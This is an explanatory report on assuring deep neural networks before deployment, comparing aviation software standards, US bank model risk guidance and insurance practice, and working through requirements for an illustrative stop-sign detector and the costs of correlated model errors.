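# Assurance of deep neural networks before deployment

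## What assurance must show, and why software methods fall short for learned models

A deep neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It is "deep" because it has many layers of simple units, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that only replaces negative sums with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

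A training program sets a neural network's weights using data, so engineers don't choose them by hand. Goodloe, in the NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, describes this difference from ordinary programming as "the data is the algorithm". In supervised learning, engineers collect examples labelled with the right answer, such as road photographs in which people have marked every stop sign. The weights start at some base value. The training program runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, works out which small change to each weight would reduce that error, and makes the changes. It repeats these steps, usually many thousands of times. Engineers guide the process through settings called hyperparameters, such as the size of each change. When training stops, the network and its final weights make up the learned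 model. The aim is generalisation, which means giving good answers on inputs not used in training.

Assurance means producing justified confidence that a system is fit for its intended use. For machine learning (ML), *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) defines it more narrowly, as generating evidence that the learned part is safe enough for its intended use. A company that deploys a model also needs evidence on matters other than safety, so the broader definition is more practical.

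Much of the evidence comes from verification, which checks that something meets its stated requirements, and from validation, which checks that the requirements and the finished system serve the real need. The word "validation" can mislead, because its meaning varies by field. Ashmore and colleagues point out that ML developers use it for the repeated scoring of a model during training, which the development team does itself to tune the process. A good score on a developer's "validation set" therefore does not show that anyone has validated the product in the engineering sense. Banks use the word for the independent review of a model.

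A stop sign detector illustrates the difference between verification and validation. In a worked example for BSI, the British standards body, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a detector that cleans up each frame from a car's camera, finds the objects in it and labels the traffic signs. An automated vehicle combines those labels with other data to decide when to brake. Engineers verify the detector by comparing its performance with the required detection rate, and validate it by checking whether a car that relies on such a detector stops where it should.

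### Four claims, and how they come apart

Before release, the deployer of this detector has to support four claims: that the model is correct for its task, that the system around it is safe, that it runs within its time and cost limits, and that the remaining business risk is acceptable.

Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. Suppose testers drive past 50 stop signs, collect 40 frames of each, and find that the detector misses the sign in 2% of the 2,000 frames. If the 40 misses are spread across the signs, the detector still finds each sign in dozens of frames, which gives the car ample grounds to stop. If all 40 are of a single sign half hidden by a branch, the car may drive through that junction. The detector scores 98% in both cases, so a model can meet its accuracy target inside an unsafe system. Conversely, a car with a mediocre detector may be safe if a stored map makes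 it stop at every known sign, whether or not the detector sees it.

If a faultless detector needs two seconds per frame on the car's own computer, a car travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) covers 40 metres before each result arrives. A faster computer would remove the delay but might make the product too expensive to sell. A car that is safe, quick to respond and affordable may still brake for advertising boards in empty streets, harmlessly but often enough to bring complaints and returns. The owners of the business must decide whether to accept that loss, and they can't decide it from an accuracy figure.

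### How aviation assures written software

For conventional software, engineers have a way to link the first two claims. The clearest example is DO-178C, the civil aviation standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in November 2011 (the European edition is ED-12C). It sorts airborne software into five levels by the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft, from Level A, the most critical, to Level E, which carries no objectives.

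DO-178C is a standard for software correctness, not safety. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, explains the reasoning, which the standard leaves implicit. A separate safety process analyses the aircraft's hazards and gives the software team a set of requirements. If that set includes everything safety depends on, software that meets it is safe, and the team can concentrate on correctness. Holloway adds that correctness does not imply safety in general; it does here only because the requirements already cover safety.

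The steps that follow are easiest to see on a small case. Here is an invented rule, from a car rather than an aircraft, that decides when to brake for a sign:

```
command = CRUISE
if sign_ahead and distance_m < 60:
    command = BRAKE
```

The system requirement is that the car stops at stop signs. The software team refines this into a high-level requirement that the software shall command braking when a stop sign is ahead and less than 60 metres away, and shall command cruising otherwise. A reviewer checks that the refinement is faithful, because software can satisfy its high-level requirements perfectly and still fail at its intended function, as Holloway and Graydon (2018) warn in *Explicate ’78*, their reconstruction of DO-178C's argument. If the car needs 90 metres to stop, for example, software that correctly implements the 60-metre requirement will still brake too late.

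The design then specifies details such as the units of distance and the default command, so that a programmer can write the code. The code must trace back to the requirements. A reviewer can check this example by reading it, because the 60 in the requirement matches the 60 in the second line of code and every line has a purpose.

Testers derive their cases from the requirement, not from the code. A sign at 40 metres should result in braking, while a sign at 80 metres, a sign at exactly 60 metres, or no sign should result in cruising. Testers run the compiled program on the computer it will run on in service and record which requirement each test checks.

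The last step is structural coverage, which Holloway describes as an analysis of the tests already run, to find code that they never exercised. People often mistake it for another kind of test. The requirements rise with criticality, starting from Level D, which needs no such analysis. At Level C the tests must execute every statement at least once, and for the rule above, the single test with a sign at 40 metres does that. At Level B every decision must also come out both true and false, which adds a test with no sign. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which each condition inside a decision must be shown to change the outcome by itself. This adds the test with a sign at 80 metres, because the first two tests don't show that distance affects the outcome. The third test would also catch a typing error that turned 60 into 600, which the first two would miss.

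Coverage analysis also exposes functions that no requirement specifies. Suppose a developer left in a branch that cancels braking whenever a test rig is plugged in. No requirement mentions the branch, so no requirement-based test would execute it. Coverage analysis would reveal this, and the developer would have to justify or delete the branch.

### The same steps on a network

Suppose a small network does the same job. It has two inputs, the sign flag and the distance, one hidden layer of eight neurons, and a single output. It learns from 10,000 records of when careful drivers began to brake. Training has to set 33 numbers, including one constant per neuron.

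The written requirement still exists, but training never uses it, and the network learns its behaviour from the records. If most of the drivers braked at 70 metres, so will the network, and if no record covers a car that sets off from five metres before the line, no one can predict its output there. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for three aerospace manufacturers, lists this first among the obstacles to certifying such systems.

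Design and traceability also break down. A reviewer who opens the file of weights finds 33 decimals. None of them is 60, and none represents the sign condition; nearly all of them jointly determine the braking distance. Treating the weights as parameter data, which DO-178C allows to be kept in a separate file, doesn't solve the problem. According to Holloway and Graydon, the objective for such a file is that it be correct and complete, and nobody can say what the correct value of the seventeenth weight would be.

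Neural networks can still be tested, but a passed test proves less. Tests of the coded rule at 40 and 80 metres, together with a reading of one comparison, settle every distance in between. A network that passes at 40 metres may still fail at 41, because nobody has read a rule that connects the two. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a study for the European aviation regulator, EASA, which found the link between requirements and implementation to be "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper also contends that even repeatability is lost, because a model may give different outputs for identical inputs. That is true of language models that pick their words by sampling, but not of a detector with fixed weights, whose outputs Bezzecchi and colleagues rightly call neither random nor unpredictable.

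Structural coverage does not work for neural networks. The program that runs a network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that one test case can reach 100% coverage. Stricter criteria hardly help. Apart from its counters, the loop in this example makes one decision, whether a sum is negative. An ordinary input will usually produce both negative and non-negative sums, so a single run can satisfy both decision coverage and MC/DC. Hains, Jakobsson and Khmelevsky (2019) explain in *Formal methods and software engineering for DL* that checks on control flow miss a network's behaviour because it lies mostly in its numerical values. Goodloe considers neuron coverage, which counts activated neurons instead of executed lines, easy to achieve and not very meaningful. If this network fails to brake at very short range, there is no faulty branch to find,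 because the fault lies in the same 33 numbers that produce its correct behaviour.

This toy could still be tested thoroughly, because it has only two inputs and a written rule to check its outputs against. A tester could try every distance from 0 to 200 metres in ten-centimetre steps, with and without a sign, in about 4,000 runs. The stop-sign detector can't be tested this way. A camera frame may hold a million pixels, so no test campaign can cover a meaningful share of the possible images. Worse, nobody knows how to define a stop sign in terms of pixels. Goodloe gives the example of an engineer who may have many gigabytes of pictures and still have no specification of a hummingbird.

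Learned models often lack what Goodloe calls an "actionable specification", a requirement precise enough to build and check against. Some do have one, such as ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, because engineers know how to build such systems by conventional means and can derive the right answers from that knowledge. Goodloe recommends that developers of safety-critical products concentrate on cases like this. Following that advice would mean waiting for more research before using networks for perception, where they are most useful because nothing else works as well.

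### The SAE and EUROCAE statement of concerns

Aviation's standards bodies reached a similar conclusion. In 2019 EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence, which EUROCAE calls WG-114 and SAE calls G-34. By early 2021 it had more than 500 engineers, including regulators and aircraft makers, according to *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021). That April the committee published a gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (SAE International, 2021; AIR6988/ER-022), which compares existing standards for aerospace systems, software and hardware with typical ML development. As Warwick reported in the trade press in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the committee concluded that existing standards are inadequate for certifying AI in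 safety-critical systems and that the industry needs new means of compliance.

EUROCAE and SAE International's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), contrasts conventional software engineering with machine learning (ML) in three ways. Conventional engineering starts from knowledge set out in requirements, while ML starts from data. Engineers design conventional software for people to read and audit, but nobody can directly understand the design of a complex learned model. Source code traces to functional requirements, but a machine-generated low-level design does not. Bezzecchi and colleagues draw further concerns from the statement. Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour that the usual methods are poor at predicting or detecting. The statistical measures that describe a learned model also bring uncertainty into otherwise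 deterministic systems.

Gabreau and colleagues asked how far a data set may contribute to the specification. Some statement of what the system is for has to exist outside the data, because if the data set were the whole specification, nobody could call it wrong. A data set with no snow-covered signs, for example, would define a detector that does not need to find them.

Conventional assurance is still useful for some learned models. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites work showing that it is compatible with ML up to Level C in selected uses, such as classifying runway signs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Level D case in which the FAA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace agreed on a method of compliance for a compact network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots.

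These are real successes, but the lower levels require little that a network cannot supply. Level D requires no structural coverage. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, detailed low-level requirements enter the argument only at Level C, where coverage means only executing each statement once. The Collins network also replaced a slower conventional algorithm, which gave engineers a source of correct answers. Bezzecchi and colleagues report no agreement even on initial guidance for Levels A and B. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report, still recommends new AI-specific standards, and EUROCAE (2026) still listed the committee's draft, ED-324, among standards under development.

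### What carries over

Hazard analysis changes little for learned models, because it concerns the whole vehicle or aircraft rather than the inner workings of a component. A missed stop sign endangers the people at the junction whether a network or a hand-written program missed it. The committee still requires a functional hazard assessment, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expect system-level safety work to stay largely the same, with some added interpretation for ML. The detector's own requirements also come from hazard analysis.

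Learned models also need configuration control, the discipline of knowing exactly which version of everything went into a product, but it has to cover more. For the coded rule it covers a source file, a compiler and some test records, while for the detector it must include the images, their labels, the hyperparameters, the training program and the weights. EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, calls for enough documentation to trace each version of a model from the raw data to the deployed product. The need is greater than in ordinary software, where a reviewer can usually follow the effects of a one-line edit, because adding one folder of photographs and retraining may change every weight in the network.

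The code that runs the model can go through the whole DO-178C chain because it does have an actionable specification, which is to perform given calculations in a given order with given weights. Programmers can trace it, test it, measure its coverage and check it for familiar faults such as arithmetic overflow. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers must integrate the code into the wider software or system before they can confirm that it matches the trained model. These checks establish that the computer faithfully calculates the function that training produced, but the code would pass them even if that function mislabelled every stop sign.

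## Deciding how much assurance a use needs

Assurance takes money, staff and time, so a deployer has to decide how much of it each use of a model needs. Deployers usually start with how much harm a failure could do. That depends more on the use than on the network, since mistakes that are acceptable when an image classifier sorts holiday photographs would be intolerable in a car.

A failure can injure people, lose money, interrupt operations, create legal liability or destroy trust. The table applies these headings to three invented uses.

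| Possible loss | Stop-sign detector in a car | Model that approves loans | Tool that drafts internal memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | A missed sign could kill someone | None directly | None |
| Financial loss | Crash claims, a recall | Bad loans, or good borrowers refused | An hour of rewriting |
| Interrupted operations | The fleet stays parked during the investigation | Staff decide by hand, or lending stops | Staff write their own memos |
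| Legal liability | Injury claims | Discrimination claims | Small, unless a memo leaves the company |
| Loss of trust | Passengers avoid the cars | Investors stop funding the loans | Staff stop using the tool |

A team can rate each cell from 1 (trivial) to 5 (catastrophic) and rank the use by its highest rating. Averaging the ratings would be a mistake, because a use rated 5 for injury and 1 for everything else would average 1.8 and rank below a use rated 2 throughout.

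The ratings also depend on what happens to the model's output. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of advice to US bank examiners, lists reversibility and autonomy among the relevant factors. A bank can reconsider a wrongly refused loan, but it may never recover a payment sent to a fraudster. Technical sophistication is a poor guide to risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, points out that a simple rule-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

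### How US banks rank their models

US banks have a detailed scheme for this kind of ranking. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2), which replaced SR 11-7, the guidance in force since 2011. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

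The agencies separate the risk in a model from the importance of its use. Inherent risk comes from the model's complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. Exposure is how much the model's output influences the bank's decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the model is for, and models used to manage financial risk or help meet regulatory requirements generally rank higher. Exposure and purpose together determine materiality. Overall model risk is inherent risk considered in light of materiality.

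Suppose a bank has one neural network that predicts defaults on $20 billion of mortgages and another, of similar design, that forecasts how many customers will visit each branch. The mortgage model is material and needs rigorous oversight. If the bank deems the branch model immaterial, it might only list the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. A plan to close branches based on the forecasts would be such a change, even if the network stayed the same.

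Material models need effective challenge, the agencies' term for critical analysis by experts. These experts need relevant knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

Validation, in the banking sense of reviewing a model, has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. Few networks rest on a theory that a reviewer could check, and the agencies accept that it may be more practical to compare a model with other models or to use interpretability measures, which estimate how inputs affect outputs.
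- **Outcomes analysis.** Reviewers compare outputs with what later happened, such as predicted defaults with actual ones. This is strong evidence, but for a mortgage model it may take years to arrive.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares SR 11-7 with its replacement, SR 26-2, and shows how much detail the agencies removed. SR 11-7 dealt at length with separate reporting lines and pay for validators. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The agencies also dropped the detailed discussion of verifying a model's computer code. Orrick reports industry complaints that examiners and banks had applied the old text too rigidly,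 especially at small banks. The change gives banks useful freedom, but a validator who reports to the developer's manager has an obvious reason to be lenient.

### Limits of the guidance

SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply, but in a footnote they keep the power to act against unlawful, unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly more guarded, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. A bank can therefore depart from the guidance, but it can't use that freedom as a defence if its models put it in danger.

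The agencies also left out generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. SR 26-2 therefore covers a network that scores loan applicants but not a language model that summarises their letters. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that this leaves bankers to work out the controls for themselves. Regulators may still ask about those controls. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations.

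In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. Following a recent executive order, the framework uses "super intelligence" for what earlier documents called AI, so it is not limited to exceptionally capable systems. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow. According to Morrison Foerster, this framework sets no enforceable standards either.

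SR 26-2 also allows a bank to use a model before validating it. Validation generally comes first, but an urgent business need may not leave time for it. Sound practice is then to explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and to add controls, such as closer monitoring or limits on use. For example, a bank might restrict an unvalidated model to $5 million of new loans, which limits the principal at risk. A carmaker has no comparable way to limit the harm from an unvalidated stop-sign detector on public roads, because the first missed sign could kill someone.

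### Where severity sets the rigour

Safety engineers set the required rigour according to how severe a failure would be, as in DO-178C's software levels. A bank using SR 26-2 decides for itself which models are material and how closely to examine them.

A system's simplicity also counts for less in safety engineering than under SR 26-2. SR 26-2 does not define a deterministic rule as a "model" if it has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so a two-line rule for when a car should brake would not count as one. A safety engineer would consider that rule's failures as severe as those of a neural network doing the same job, because either could cause the same crash. Both therefore need scrutiny, though the network needs different evidence.

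The approaches differ most in how they treat small, frequent losses. A bank can reasonably count 10,000 errors of $200 as equal to one error of $2 million, but few people would accept an avoidable death because the same design saved other passengers a few minutes each. When a use threatens both lives and money, the severity of the possible injury should therefore set the minimum rigour, and the deployer can use financial calculations to decide whether to exceed it.

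### What errors cost and when review pays

For purely financial losses, the basic calculation is short. Take an invented company whose model makes one million decisions a year with an error rate of 0.5%, where each error costs $200:

```
expected annual loss = decisions × error rate × cost per error
                     = 1,000,000 × 0.005 × $200
                     = $1,000,000
```

The company can use this figure to set an assurance budget. If further testing and retraining cut the error rate to 0.4%, the company would save $200,000 a year. Spending $150,000 on that work would pay off within a year, while spending $500,000 would pay off only if the improvement lasted more than two and a half years.

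Human review can also reduce the loss. Suppose a review costs $4 and always catches an error. If *p* is the chance that a particular decision is wrong, review saves *p* × $200 on average, which exceeds its cost when *p* is above 2%.

The average decision has only a 0.5% chance of error, so reviewing everything would cost $4 million to prevent $1 million of losses. Reviewing only the riskier decisions can save money if the company can find them. Suppose it can pick out 100,000 decisions that contain 4,000 of the year's 5,000 errors, a 4% chance of error. Reviewing them costs $400,000 and prevents $800,000 of losses. The 1,000 errors elsewhere still cost $200,000, so the total cost falls from $1 million to $600,000.

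If reviewers catch only half the errors, the break-even chance doubles to 4%, and the saving in this example disappears. The result also depends on a trustworthy estimate of *p* for each decision. A network's own confidence score may be a bad estimate, particularly for inputs unlike its training data.

### Many errors at once

With an expected loss of $1 million a year, the company may still lose much more or less than that in any given year. If errors were independent, like separate rolls of a die, the yearly number of errors would have a standard deviation of about 70, and the loss would almost always fall within $50,000 of the average.

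Errors from a single model are often not independent, because every decision uses the same weights. Suppose a data supplier starts to send monthly incomes in a field that used to hold annual incomes. Every applicant now appears to earn a twelfth of their real income, and half the model's decisions are wrong. The company makes about 2,740 decisions a day. If nobody notices for ten days, it makes about 13,700 wrong decisions and loses $2.7 million, well over twice its expected loss for a year.

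If such an event happened once in ten years, it would add only $270,000 to the average annual loss. But the full $2.7 million would fall in a single year, and a company with $2 million in reserve might not survive it. Last year's error rate does not reflect this risk if the data feed worked all year.

Human review may also fail when the company most needs it. A team that reviews 100,000 decisions a year can handle about 274 a day. If the change in the data pushes half of each day's decisions over the 2% threshold, about 1,370 a day will need review, five times what the team can handle. Worse, the model's confidence scores may stay high, so that no decisions are flagged. Deployers therefore also need runtime monitors that can detect changes in the inputs.

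Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, ran out of review capacity in this way in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Many asked for confirmation at about the same time, which created a backlog. The delayed responses added to the congestion, and Waymo paused the service. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described cars freezing mid-journey around the city. The confirmation procedure dated from Waymo's early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts. An estimate based on how often one car asks for help on an ordinary day would not have predicted the backlog.

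Models that share data, assumptions or methods can also fail together, so SR 26-2 advises banks to assess risk in aggregate as well as model by model. In the example above, a fraud model that used the same income field would go wrong at the same time as the lending model.

### A lending model that was too cautious

Upstart, a US company that uses AI models to approve and price loans for banks and investors, provides a well-documented case of lost business. It launched an underwriting model called Model 22 in May 2025. That summer, signs of economic stress led its models to approve slightly fewer people and charge higher interest rates. According to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% in the second quarter to 20.6% in the third, although applications reached their highest level in more than three years. Revenue from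 fees was about $259 million, roughly 6%, or $16 million, below the company's internal expectations. The finance chief attributed the shortfall mainly to the models.

The company also cut its full-year forecast for fee revenue from about $990 million to $946 million, according to the shareholders' *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026). The models may not explain the whole cut, because Upstart also planned to lower its charges slightly. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reported that the shares opened 14.8% lower the next day. Upstart still earned net income of $32 million for the quarter, about three times what analysts had expected.

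Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, said the model was "maybe overreacting" but also called its caution "a feature, not a bug", and added that "we don't overrule the model". The technology chief, Paul Gu, attributed part of the reaction to sampling and measurement error, which the company said it had since cut by about half. Outsiders can't determine how much of the caution was mistaken, because nobody can observe whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Outcomes analysis has the same limitation for any lending model that decides which loans are made.

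Gu also said that the model was better than ever at separating good borrowers from bad. A validator who looked only at that measure would have seen the model improving in a quarter when it cost the business revenue. The losses were correlated because a single reading of the economy affected decisions across more than two million applications.

Upstart may also face legal costs. A shareholder sued in April 2026, alleging that the company had overstated Model 22's accuracy and hidden the model's tendency to overreact. These claims are unproven. The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) counted the case as the year's eighth AI-related securities suit and called it surprising that the trouble came from a lending model that was too strict rather than too lenient. A team that ranked this use only by the cost of bad loans would have missed the loss that occurred.

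### What insurers will cover

A company may be unable to insure against such losses, because US insurers have been withdrawing from some of them. TechRepublic's *Insurers Get Risk Averse With AI Coverage* (November 2025) reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were seeking regulators' approval to limit their exposure to claims involving AI agents and chatbots. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* gives correlated losses as a leading reason. An insurer can absorb the losses from one customer's faulty chatbot, but a fault in a model that thousands of customers share could bring thousands of claims in the same week. The Marketing AI Institute reports that Chubb has agreed to cover some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents of this kind.

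Many of the new exclusions use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts policy language for the US market. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions for general liability policies, which cover claims that the policyholder harmed someone else. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Another excludes only advertising injury, and the third applies to injury or damage from products and completed work.

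Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level filing records for such exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, up from none in mid-2025. These are regulatory filings, so they don't show how many customers have lost cover. A lawyer whom Jergler interviewed expected that to become clear only as policies come up for renewal.

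The ISO wording concerns generative AI, so it would not obviously affect a claim over a stop-sign detector. WR Berkley's proposal, as the Marketing AI Institute describes it, would bar claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI. Many other policies do not mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that this silence could lead to disputed claims. Whatever the wording, liability insurance would not have covered Upstart's missing fees, because it pays for harm to others and not for revenue that a company failed to earn.

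Specialist AI insurance policies are appearing, much as separate cyber insurance did a decade ago. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, argues that insurers should encourage good risk management instead of excluding AI from coverage. Lower premiums for well-assured models would give companies a financial reason to do assurance work, just as fire insurance discounts encourage them to install sprinklers. Lower premiums would do less to prevent the losses insurers fear most, because even a carefully tested model can fail for all its users at once if they all encounter the same unfamiliar input.

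## Turning a tolerable risk into requirements for the model

Once a team knows how severe a missed stop sign could be, it still has to decide how often the detector may miss one. Engineers work this out from the vehicle down to the network:

1. Define the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system has to work.
2. Find the hazards that could arise in those conditions.
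3. Set a tolerable rate for each hazard.
4. Allocate part of that rate to the ML component, meaning the learned model plus the data processing it needs.
5. Write requirements for the component that a tester can check.

A rate per mile becomes a rate per sign, then per camera frame, and finally a score on a set of test images. Each conversion rests on assumptions, and a wrong assumption can make an unsafe detector look good enough.

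### Defining the operating conditions

An ODD for the car might include UK public roads, day and night, in up to moderate rain, and exclude snow. That is enough to decide where the car may drive, but too coarse to specify a network's inputs. At 80 metres, a sign 75 centimetres wide is only about 16 pixels wide in an image that spans 60 degrees and 1,920 pixels. Hawkins therefore describes the detector's inputs both as road conditions and as data with a given image size and resolution.

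Aviation has a similar split but uses confusingly different names. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) follows EASA in using "operational domain" for the whole system and "ODD" for a finer description that applies only to the ML part and gives the range and distribution of each parameter. Developers need the distribution because a detector's overall failure rate depends on how often each condition occurs.

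According to Werner and colleagues, a domain description is complete only if it includes every attribute that matters for safety. Nobody can prove that for open roads, but Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe a sensible method in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*. In their example, a system that keeps a car centred in its lane, engineers start from one simple set of conditions, such as sunshine, and add variations such as rain until the sets cover the whole ODD. They also record the attributes they leave out as irrelevant, such as air temperature, which lets a reviewer object, for example, that frost forms on the lens.

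### Hazards that arise without a fault

Car engineers use the ISO 26262 series of standards for hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable or a programming error. A stop-sign detector can also cause a crash without a malfunction. If low sun washes out the sign, the car may drive through the junction even though the camera, computer and code all work as built.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers these hazards in *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022). The standard attributes them to functional insufficiencies in specification or performance. If nobody specified what the car should do when a road worker holds up a stop sign, the specification is insufficient. If the network can't find a sign against low sun, its performance is insufficient, and the low sun is the triggering condition. ISO leaves cyberattacks to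 other standards and lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

To address an insufficiency, engineers have to improve the function, restrict where the car uses it, or hand control to someone else. Replacing parts doesn't help, because the sun would affect a new camera in the same way.

The hazard analysis starts with what the vehicle might do wrong. Around stop signs, it might fail to stop, stop for no reason, or obey a sign meant for another road. The next step is to work out which detector errors could lead to each of these. One missed frame rarely matters. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stationary vehicle. The tracking software, which remembers objects from frame to frame, drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The dangerous event is a run of 14 misses, and a count of single misses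 doesn't show whether such a run occurred.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) use the term "hazardous misperception pattern" for a driving situation combined with such a sequence of errors. They suggest using CV-HAZOP to find the conditions that provoke these patterns. Analysts break computer vision into stages and apply guide words, such as "less" or "none", to each stage to find ways it could go wrong.

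No method finds every hazard, so Salay and colleagues also estimate what their analysis missed. The crash scenarios published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, account for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and the other 0.6% could serve as that estimate. They acknowledge that this applies data on human drivers to automated ones. That would be risky for stop signs, because an automated vehicle might brake for a picture of one on an advertising board, which few people would do.

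### Allocating the tolerable rate

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) lists three sources for the tolerable rate: the record of an existing system, published standards, and the judgement of experts and users. Salay and colleagues treat the total tolerable rate as a budget shared among the hazard patterns, so allowing more for one leaves less for the others.

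In the BSI example, the analysis yields a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, but Hawkins gives no figure. As an illustration, suppose the carmaker tolerates one car driving through a stop sign per 100,000 miles, its cars meet 500 signs per 1,000 miles, and a stored map makes the car stop at 90% of the signs that the detector misses:

```
signs met in 100,000 miles   = 50,000
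tolerable rate for the car   = 1 in 50,000 signs
share the map fails to catch = 10%
tolerable detector misses    = (1 / 50,000) / 0.10
                             = 1 in 5,000 signs
```

The map makes the detector's task ten times easier only if the two fail independently. A temporary sign at roadworks is likely to be missing from the map, and it may also stand at an odd height that makes it harder for the detector to recognise.

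Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives the same figure for an aircraft. A network detects no-entry signs while the aircraft taxis, and the system alerts the pilots. Because the pilots are also watching for signs, a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 flight hours. An analysis of the system's possible failures allocates 4 in 10,000 per flight to missed signs. An aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight, so the limit per sign is 2 in 10,000, or 1 in 5,000. The lenient starting limit would not be justified for a driverless car, because it has no driver who is also watching for signs.

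### The stop-sign requirements

From the tolerable number of misses, the frame rate, the way the car makes decisions and its braking distance, Hawkins derives three safety requirements:

- The detector shall correctly detect stop signs on the car's planned path in 95% of frames where a sign exists within 80 metres.
- Where no stop sign exists, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
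- It shall place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement needs rewording because, read literally, it could permit false detections in up to 99% of frames. The sensible reading is that the detector must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames, which leaves up to 1% for false detections. At ten frames a second, a car on roads without stop signs processes 36,000 frames an hour, so even this reading allows up to 360 false detections an hour.

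Software after the detector has to filter out false detections. If it acts only on three detections in a row, and false detections are independent, about one false alarm gets through every 28 hours. An advertising board that resembles a stop sign would pass the filter, because it looks much the same in every frame. At 20 metres a second, each extra frame the filter requires means the vehicle travels two metres further before responding to a real sign.

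### From frames to signs

The first requirement looks very safe if misses are independent. With a 5% chance of a miss in each frame, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion. A car travelling at 20 metres a second has time for only six frames, at ten a second, because it needs 67 of its 80 metres to stop when braking at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared. The chance of six misses in a row is still only 1 in 64 million.

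The misses may instead all fall on the same signs, like the one half hidden by a branch. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, a detector that never finds 5% of signs and always finds the rest also scores 95%. But it misses one sign in twenty, which is 250 times the illustrative limit of 1 in 5,000.

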